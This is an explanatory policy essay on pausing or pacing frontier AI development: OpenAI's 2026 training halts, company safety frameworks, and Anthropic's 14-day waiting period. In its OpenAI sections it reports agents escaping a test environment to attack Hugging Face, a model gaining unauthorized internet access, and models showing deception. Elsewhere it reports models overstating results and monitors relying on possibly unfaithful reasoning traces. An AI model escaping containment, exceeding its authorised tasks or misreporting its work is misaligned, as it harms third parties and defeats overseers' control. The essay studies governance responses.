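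Exempting safety research from the cap would give companies another way to evade it, by labeling ordinary research as safety research. Calero suggests instead that a company could earn a higher cap by persuading a regulator, with a detailed safety case, that it can handle faster progress. This would reward safety work, but the regulator would need staff able to judge such a case.

A country could impose all three parts by law on companies under its jurisdiction. Calero thinks the United States could act alone if its lead over China grew large enough, but would otherwise need an international agreement.

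## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

A developer can carry on its research as usual until it finds evidence of danger, then pause until it has dealt with the problem, whereas a compute cap limits research all the time. OpenAI paused training twice in August and September 2026. The first pause was also the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

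### From the 2023 letter to safety frameworks

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

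The letter covered only the largest training runs, so it would have left much research on methods unrestricted. It also called for everyone to stop at once, including people who saw no danger in existing models. Safety frameworks avoid the disagreement over whether current models are dangerous. A developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, tests its models for them and commits to certain precautions if a model reaches a set threshold. Someone who expects such models to be decades away gives up little by agreeing to this. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the approach and calls for companies to be ready to pause development or release if the planned safeguards are not in place.

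Anthropic adopted the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since revised their rules:

| Framework | What the developer must do at the highest thresholds | Does it promise to stop? | Exception for competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have safeguards during development as well as before release | Yes, until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards, but must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival |
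| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Review a safety case before release, and before large-scale internal use if the model could automate AI research | No, but it may put release or development on hold | It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Publish regular reports on the risks and its safeguards | Only if it thinks that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | It makes no promise to delay if it is not ahead |

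A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. When Anthropic dropped that commitment, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it would help nobody for the company to stop on its own while competitors rushed ahead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls its highest level "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

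### What OpenAI stopped, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced this pause on 18 August without giving the dates, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) places it in late July.

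On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, after internal tests, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. It paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also expanded its safety testing. By 18 August, OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

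Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that Astra's result was a sign that new models would "do quite unprecedented things in the real world".

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

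On 20 September a research model gained unauthorized, limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September. But Kahn quotes OpenAI's Micah Carroll as writing that all use of these models "remains stopped", so the halt probably began earlier. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October.

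Before that pause ended, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, gave this as the reason for shelving it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the tests had found more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter.

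Both of OpenAI's broad halts followed security incidents, while a capability threshold led to narrower restrictions on Astra.

### Release, training, internal use and research

A company can hold back a finished model from the public, stop training new ones, stop its own staff from using a model, or stop experiments on better methods. OpenAI's decisions affected these activities differently:

| Decision | Release | Training | Internal use | Research on methods |
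|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause after the July attack | Work on products continued | Reinforcement learning stopped on the latest models meant for release | Stopped at first where models could run code or reach the internet | Continued, but some experiments had to wait for safer systems |
| Restrictions on Astra, from 7 August | Delayed | Largest run on hold until 28 August, smaller runs continued | Stopped where it did not meet the new security rules | Continued outside the paused Astra work |
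| Halt from 20 September to 1 October | Not part of the halt | Stopped for the most capable models | Stopped for the same models | Still possible with less capable models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Stopped | No separate halt | No separate halt | No separate halt |

Withholding a release does little to slow algorithmic progress at the company that withholds it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its researchers still had the model and knew how they had trained it. They could study its faults and use what they had learned in the next version. OpenAI could also run more experiments on chips that would have served customers. Companies that are behind lose more, because they cannot query the model to distil it and they learn less about what is possible. A long delay would also reduce the revenue that pays for chips, but OpenAI had another version on sale within about two months.

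The September halt affected research more directly because it covered internal use. For eleven days, OpenAI's researchers could use weaker models but not their strongest AI assistants. The halt also interrupted safety research that required running the most capable models. In August, OpenAI had limited the disruption to such research by moving safety and alignment experiments to its new secure systems first.

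### How much the pauses slowed OpenAI

The two broad halts lasted 14 and 11 days, a total of 25 days, or just under 7% of a year. If all of OpenAI's research on methods had stopped for those days, and the company had made up none of the lost work afterwards, its methods would have improved 2.8-fold that year instead of threefold.

The real loss must have been smaller, because much of the research continued. If the halts removed half of the company's research input, progress would have been 34% slower while they lasted, as in the first example of the growth equation. The 25 days of halts would then have set progress back by about eight and a half days. Some restrictions lasted longer. If the first halt began on 20 July, the largest training run was held up for another 25 days after that halt ended. If that run and the other paused Astra work made up a fifth of research input, this further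 delay would have set progress back by about three more days. The total loss would then be about 12 days of progress, or 3% of a year.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of its research stopped. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend roughly $9 billion on research compute in 2025. At that rate, 25 days of complete idleness would waste about $600 million, and the 2026 budget was probably larger. Forlini cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at only $4 million to $15 million.

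The safeguards that OpenAI introduced after the first pause could slow it more than the pauses themselves. The company now uses AI systems to watch other models during reinforcement learning and evaluation. It estimates that this takes an extra 20% or so of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Suppose all of its experiment compute carried this overhead:

1. Only 1/1.2, or 83%, of the compute would be left for the experiments themselves.
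2. If compute and labour contribute equally, research input would fall by about 9%.
3. If researchers increase 2.4-fold and experiment compute threefold a year, as in earlier examples, research input grows about 2.7-fold a year. It would make up the loss in about a month.

OpenAI's methods would then be about a month behind where they would otherwise have been, even though its chips kept running. The actual delay should be shorter, because the monitoring covers only the more capable models, and only when they use tools.

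In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A one-week wait before each of four runs a year would total 28 days, slightly more than the two halts combined. The effect on methods would again depend on how much other research continued during each wait.

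OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. This is the best reply to critics who dismiss the pauses as brief interruptions, but it is weak evidence that algorithmic progress has slowed, because a model can be held for months awaiting approval while researchers build its successor.

### Did rivals slow down or gain?

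If one of several equally advanced developers stops for a few weeks, the others can move the frontier forward without it. On 14 August, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI announced its first pause four days later. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. But by early September, Anthropic had also paused some training of unreleased models, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

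Both companies therefore slowed some of their work that summer, without a public agreement to do so. Condon reports that several other AI companies disclosed incidents involving their own models, but a company can disclose an incident without pausing training. No published measurement shows that a rival gained on OpenAI because of the pauses. Any such gain would be hard to detect, because outsiders compare models by release date and developers release major models only every few months.

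The average gap in Epoch AI's comparison is seven months. If OpenAI had stopped completely for 25 days while a Chinese developer that far behind kept its usual pace, the gap would have shrunk by about 12%, which is a rough upper limit on the gain. A developer only a month behind could have nearly caught up. How much a pause weakens a company's competitive position thus depends heavily on the size of its lead, which is why Anthropic made its promise to delay conditional on having one.

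OpenAI has used this argument to call for common rules. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the proposal and notes that it does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check. Pachocki also wants tools for coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries.

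A government could make such thresholds law, but President Trump rejected the idea during OpenAI's second pause. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

### Can tests decide when to stop?

OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber capability includes words such as "many" and "hardened", which experts can interpret differently. Standard tests did not settle whether Astra met the definition. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that some of the answers might have been in its training data. The company built a new test from 20 recent flaws and also asked experts to assess the model. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion.

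OpenAI dealt with this vagueness by acting while it was still unsure, which is a reasonable way to use an imprecise threshold as long as the company really does treat doubt as a reason to stop. It has similar discretion over when to restart, because the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The September pause had a more specific condition for ending. OpenAI promised to confirm that it had closed a known gap in its network controls and then to test the system further. The pause may have been short because engineers can check such a condition within days, faster than they could check whether a model had the right goals.

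Cyber thresholds are also poorly suited to slowing algorithmic progress. A method that cut the cost of training by 90% would not trigger one unless a model trained with it became good at hacking. The framework's category for AI self-improvement is more relevant. A model reaches the Critical level in that category if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The speed criterion would require the company to stop only after months of unusually fast progress.

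Tests can also miss a danger. In July, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used these failures to design new tests. The incident of 20 September happened about a month after OpenAI announced stronger controls. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems.

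OpenAI's response is to keep monitoring models after they pass their tests. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. This could replace some company-wide halts with much smaller ones, and can catch problems that nobody thought to test for. But the system relies partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect why the model acts as it does.

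The tests are still useful. In one that imitated the conditions of the July attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Alignment tests later gave OpenAI a reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model in the same line. OpenAI would have had little reason to act on that result if it only wanted favourable ones.

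### OpenAI as its own judge

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided when to resume training. Under its framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees their decisions. The leaders who decide on a pause also answer to investors, and a long delay before a share sale could be costly.

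OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. METR's and Redwood's findings suggest that outsiders can find problems the company has missed, although only OpenAI could decide what to do about them.

Law gives outsiders somewhat more power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which apply to models above certain compute thresholds. Its separate Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which can go beyond what the law requires. Those additional promises are voluntary, so OpenAI can rewrite them whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its own in February. A regulator could legally require a developer to keep a promise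 to stop, but would need access to unreleased models to know when the promise applied.

### Would progress jump after a pause?

Calero's objection to short halts also applies here, since chips keep arriving and researchers keep having ideas while work is stopped. Suppose a developer stops improving its methods for six months but keeps hiring and buying chips, so its potential research input keeps growing 2.7-fold a year. When it resumes, it has 1.64 times as much research input as before the pause. Under the growth equation with λ at 0.6, its methods would then improve roughly 1.35 times as fast, or about 4.4-fold a year instead of threefold.

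This burst fades as the easier ideas run out. If the developer's steady rate before the pause was threefold a year, it would recover about half of the lost progress in 14 months. The same calculation gives a speed-up of only about 2% after an eleven-day halt.

A company cannot recover all the progress it loses during a pause. Computing time on idle chips is lost for good, and researchers who return with a long list of ideas still have to test them one by one. Catching up also does less harm if the company used the pause to prepare. OpenAI barred internet access for frontier training before resuming it in October, so any burst of progress took place under tighter controls.

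The danger is greater after a long pause, when a developer may have enough new chips to train a much larger model than it has ever tested. The developer can reduce that danger by restarting in stages, as OpenAI did in August when it ran smaller training jobs under the new controls before restarting the large one. But a company that fears it has fallen behind has a strong reason to shorten those stages, and OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

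## Anthropic's waiting period before new models do AI research

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that for the first 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. This delay applies even when nothing has gone wrong, whereas OpenAI paused its training after its models had misbehaved or come close to a dangerous capability.

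### Why automated research changes the problem

Visa restrictions on researchers and withholding papers from rivals have little effect on an AI model that works in its own developer's data centre. The model needs no visa, can read the company's unpublished methods, and can run in as many copies as the company has chips for. As models take over more of the research, the supply of labour depends less on hiring and more on how many chips a developer owns and how capable its best model is. A compute cap limits the number of chips, while a waiting period limits how capable a model the company can use for research, because it has to keep working with the previous one for a while.

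The wait also slows the feedback between generations of models. If a new model can start improving its successor on the day its training ends, each generation arrives sooner than the last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

### How much research AI already does

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a good training method by themselves. It gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to match a recent human method that they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. These models already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker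 evidence that models can invent such a method.

The companies describe much faster change. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate their research by 2028. In a public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just below 2 and describing a figure above 2 as plausible.

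The best outside evidence comes from the evaluation group METR. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute and staff numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions.

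That estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main measurement at 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than rivals' models.

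According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But as of August, Epoch AI's tests of models from many developers showed no recent speed-up.

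Epoch AI's October result and METR's estimate can both be right, because Epoch AI asked models to do a whole research project alone, while Anthropic's staff choose the questions and give AI the parts it does well. Much of that work is programming, and faster programming does not speed up research by the same factor. If coding took half of a researcher's time and nothing could speed up the other half, even instant coding would only double the pace. A discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa applies this limit to Anthropic's reported rise in code output.

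Choosing which experiments to run may be the harder part to automate, but models are improving at that too. IFP cites an experiment at Anthropic in which models worked for several days on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

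### From a staff letter to a waiting period

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. The signatories believed that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should have the option of slowing it. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or name a speed.

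In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He was also worried about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

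Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two, spent on making models behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He proposed three steps:

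1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

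*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) introduced the waiting period and set out five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and further limits on the pace of the frontier. The speed limit is meant to stop development short of what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI to filter data and speed up calculations for years, so a ban on all AI assistance would prohibit much ordinary work. A waiting period avoids the need to decide which kinds of assistance are dangerous.

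Anthropic adopted a shorter version than the one Amodei wants in law, and it also delayed its next pretraining run:

| | Anthropic's own wait | Wait proposed for a law | Anthropic's pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could increase substantially | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 |
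| What stops | Use of the new model in research to make future models more capable | The same, for models with significantly greater capabilities | Pretraining of the next model |
| What continues | Research with older models, and safety and security work with the new one | Research with older models | Experiments and research on methods |
| Status | Voluntary experiment | Proposal | Voluntary, and longer if safety work is not ready |

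The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic may lengthen its waiting period over time. Amodei said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Michael Parekh, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved.

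### What a wait costs in research time

During the wait, researchers go on working with the previous model, so the company loses only the advantage that the new one would have given. Suppose the new model multiplies research speed by m, and the wait lasts w days. In those w days the company does work that would have taken w/m days with the new model. The delay is therefore:

w − w/m = w(1 − 1/m)

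| Gain from the new model (m) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.3 | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

If methods improve threefold a year and m is 1.3, a 14-day wait leaves a company's methods about 1% less efficient than they would otherwise have been, and a 90-day wait leaves them about 6% less efficient.

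The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The previous model stays available and works as fast as before.
- Without the rule, researchers would use the new model fully from the day its training ended. In practice they need time to test it, so part of the wait may cost nothing.
- The company does not make up the lost work later.
- m compares one model with the model just before it. METR's doubling compares a whole period with an earlier one, and two or three successive models with m = 1.3 would be enough to produce it.

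The value of 1.3 is only an illustration. It would be lower if experiment compute limited research more than labour did, and higher if a new model could do a kind of work that its predecessor could not.

A single wait costs little, but a company that trains a series of models has to wait after each one. Suppose each new model needs as much work as people and AI do in 90 days at today's speed, and each makes research 1.3 times as fast. The days until each model is ready are then:

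| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Second | 159 | 162 | 180 |
| Fourth | 253 | 263 | 307 |
| Sixth | 309 | 325 | 397 |

The short wait delays the sixth model by 16 days and the long one by nearly three months.

The example also supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod. With no wait, the intervals between models shrink so quickly that, in theory, an unlimited number of generations would arrive within 390 days. Real progress would meet other limits first, such as the time that experiments take. But any fixed wait is enough to prevent such a runaway, because nobody can use a model for research until the wait after its training has passed. The rule has its strongest effect when progress is fastest. If a company could train a new generation every week, a 14-day wait would mean that its researchers were using a model two generations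 behind its best one.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each improvement.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays were about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Both estimates use a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Eli Lifland belongs, so they are not independent. Lifland also assumed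 that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposed law covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small upgrades.

The six-week pretraining delay looks larger but probably slows research less. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Experiments continue during the delay, and chips reserved for pretraining could be used to run more of them. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is referring to the competitive risk to Anthropic, which can be large even if methods improve almost as fast as before.

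### Is two weeks far too short?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who writes about AI risk, thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would bring AI that the company could no longer stop. Even if all progress halted during each wait, humanity would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers this estimate generous to Anthropic, since six generations may be too many and research would continue during the waits. By the formula above, with m = 1.3, six waits would gain only about 19 days.

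Häggström's stronger objection is that Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has not imposed it on Anthropic alone. Häggström argues that a company at risk of destroying the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and warn the public.

Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes careful companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Anyone who shares these beliefs can reasonably see a short wait as a trial of a rule that might later require a longer wait and apply to everyone. Lifland, who would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, still thinks practising the method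 has some value.

The estimates support Häggström's side of the argument about length. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but in Gould and Bostock's model even the 60-day wait gains about four months. A law that started at 60 days would come closer to his goal only if the agency used its power to lengthen the wait, or if the wait were combined with other measures such as a cap on research compute.

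Anthropic's two-week wait may not make up for the effect of its own models if they have driven rivals to move faster. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but he thinks it can also lead others to adopt better safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues in reply that Anthropic encourages both this race and the race to move faster, and that its safety practices are still far from adequate.

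### How embedded evaluators could check the wait

A company could break a waiting rule without outsiders knowing, because they can't see which model helped an engineer write a piece of code. The new model may also be identical to one the company is allowed to use for safety work. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the company, as some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. They would check that the company follows its own rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.

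To check a wait, they would have to establish when training ended, whether the model was capable enough for the rule to apply, and what the staff then used it for. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a procedure for the date:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves versions of the model, known as checkpoints.
2. For each checkpoint it wants to use, it sends an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights. Changing any weight changes the hash, so the developer cannot later substitute a different model.
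3. The developer may test that checkpoint for safety, but may not use it for anything else until a fixed number of days has passed.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident.

The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer could keep training the model during the wait. A rule that also stopped training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and could lead to a jump in capability afterwards.

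The auditor can use a hash to check which weights existed on a certain date, but not what anyone did with them. To check their use, evaluators would need records of the company's internal use, and someone would have to judge whether each task was safety or capability research. Some work may be both. For example, finding a flaw in how a model reasons may make it safer and more capable. Exploiting this ambiguity is probably the easiest way around Anthropic's rule, because the company permits safety and security work during the 14 days.

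METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what evaluators can achieve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider who had seen only the public report would have had much less basis for that judgement.

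METR took no payment for the same project, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect secrets that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions on risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. An evaluator with these rights could report that a company had broken its waiting rule, but readers might have to trust the report without seeing the evidence. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, which an evaluator would need to catch a violation.

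### The Institute for Progress's conditional version

Anthropic's wait applies to every frontier model, however dangerous its research turns out to be. IFP would slow research only if that research passed a threshold. It thinks "pacing" is a vague term that could cover many policies, and that governments should not lightly give up faster economic growth or new cures for disease. It proposes an "if-then" rule with two parts.

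Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move chips and people to serving users, building applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand their effects. The company could continue its other research, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

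This version is easier for people who disagree about the future to agree on. Someone who expects automated research to make little difference can accept a limit that would never apply if they are right, just as sceptics could accept the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. It also wastes less if the danger never appears. IFP wants any early policy to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage, and Anthropic's unilateral wait does not meet that condition.

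The threshold is hard to recognise in time. Anthropic and METR had access to much of the same private evidence and still disagreed about whether the July models had crossed an early-warning line. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a rule that applied at twofold might already be in force or might be years away. If research is speeding up quickly, a few months of argument over the measurement could use up the time the rule was meant to gain. A fixed wait requires deciding which models it covers, but it does not depend on measuring how fast research is going.

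The two approaches could be combined. A short wait could apply to all new frontier models, and crossing a threshold could lengthen it. IFP's recommendations for better measurement and more disclosure would help with either approach.

### Do leading companies profit from slowing down?

Critics suspect the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect their business. If all of them slow together, each can spend less on the next model and sell its existing ones for longer, while customers wait for improvements. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies that help write a law can also shape it to burden smaller rivals.

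Investors seemed to like Anthropic's announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on the news, and Reuters put the rise at about 8% in early trading. The rise is weak evidence that the delay is profitable. The company had gone public only that month, its shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, and investors may have been reacting to several announcements in the same essay.

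The terms of the wait also give little support to the charge. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh, so it would slow the leaders and let the companies behind them narrow the gap. Anthropic is currently the only company slowed by its 14-day wait. Only an agreement among the leading companies, especially one that also limited what they sell, would give them a clear opportunity to profit at their customers' expense.

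### The legal obstacle to an agreement

American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky even if its purpose is safety. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

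Antitrust law lets a company slow down by itself, and generally lets it ask the government to pass a law that slows everyone. Anthropic's wait is an example of the first, and Amodei's proposed legislation is an example of the second. His plan for companies to coordinate limits on progress fits neither case, and he acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

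On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Executives can endorse the same policy independently, so similar behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. But a lawsuit can be expensive even for a company that wins, and lawyers may advise executives to say less to each other about the pace of AI development.

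In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could shelter agreements on prices or products that have nothing to do with safety. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which exchanges they consider acceptable, such as sharing test methods or incident reports. But guidance would not stop private customers from suing for three times their losses. It would help with safety talks but give little protection to companies that agreed to hold back their models for 90 days. A law that imposed the same wait on each company would avoid this problem because the companies would not need an agreement.

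### What governments have required so far

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

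None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI or which models it may use in its research. The auditors could make a later limit easier to enforce, and Amodei welcomes the Accord for promoting steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But if an auditor finds a company's controls adequate, these commitments give the auditor no reason to object when a new model immediately starts work on its successor.

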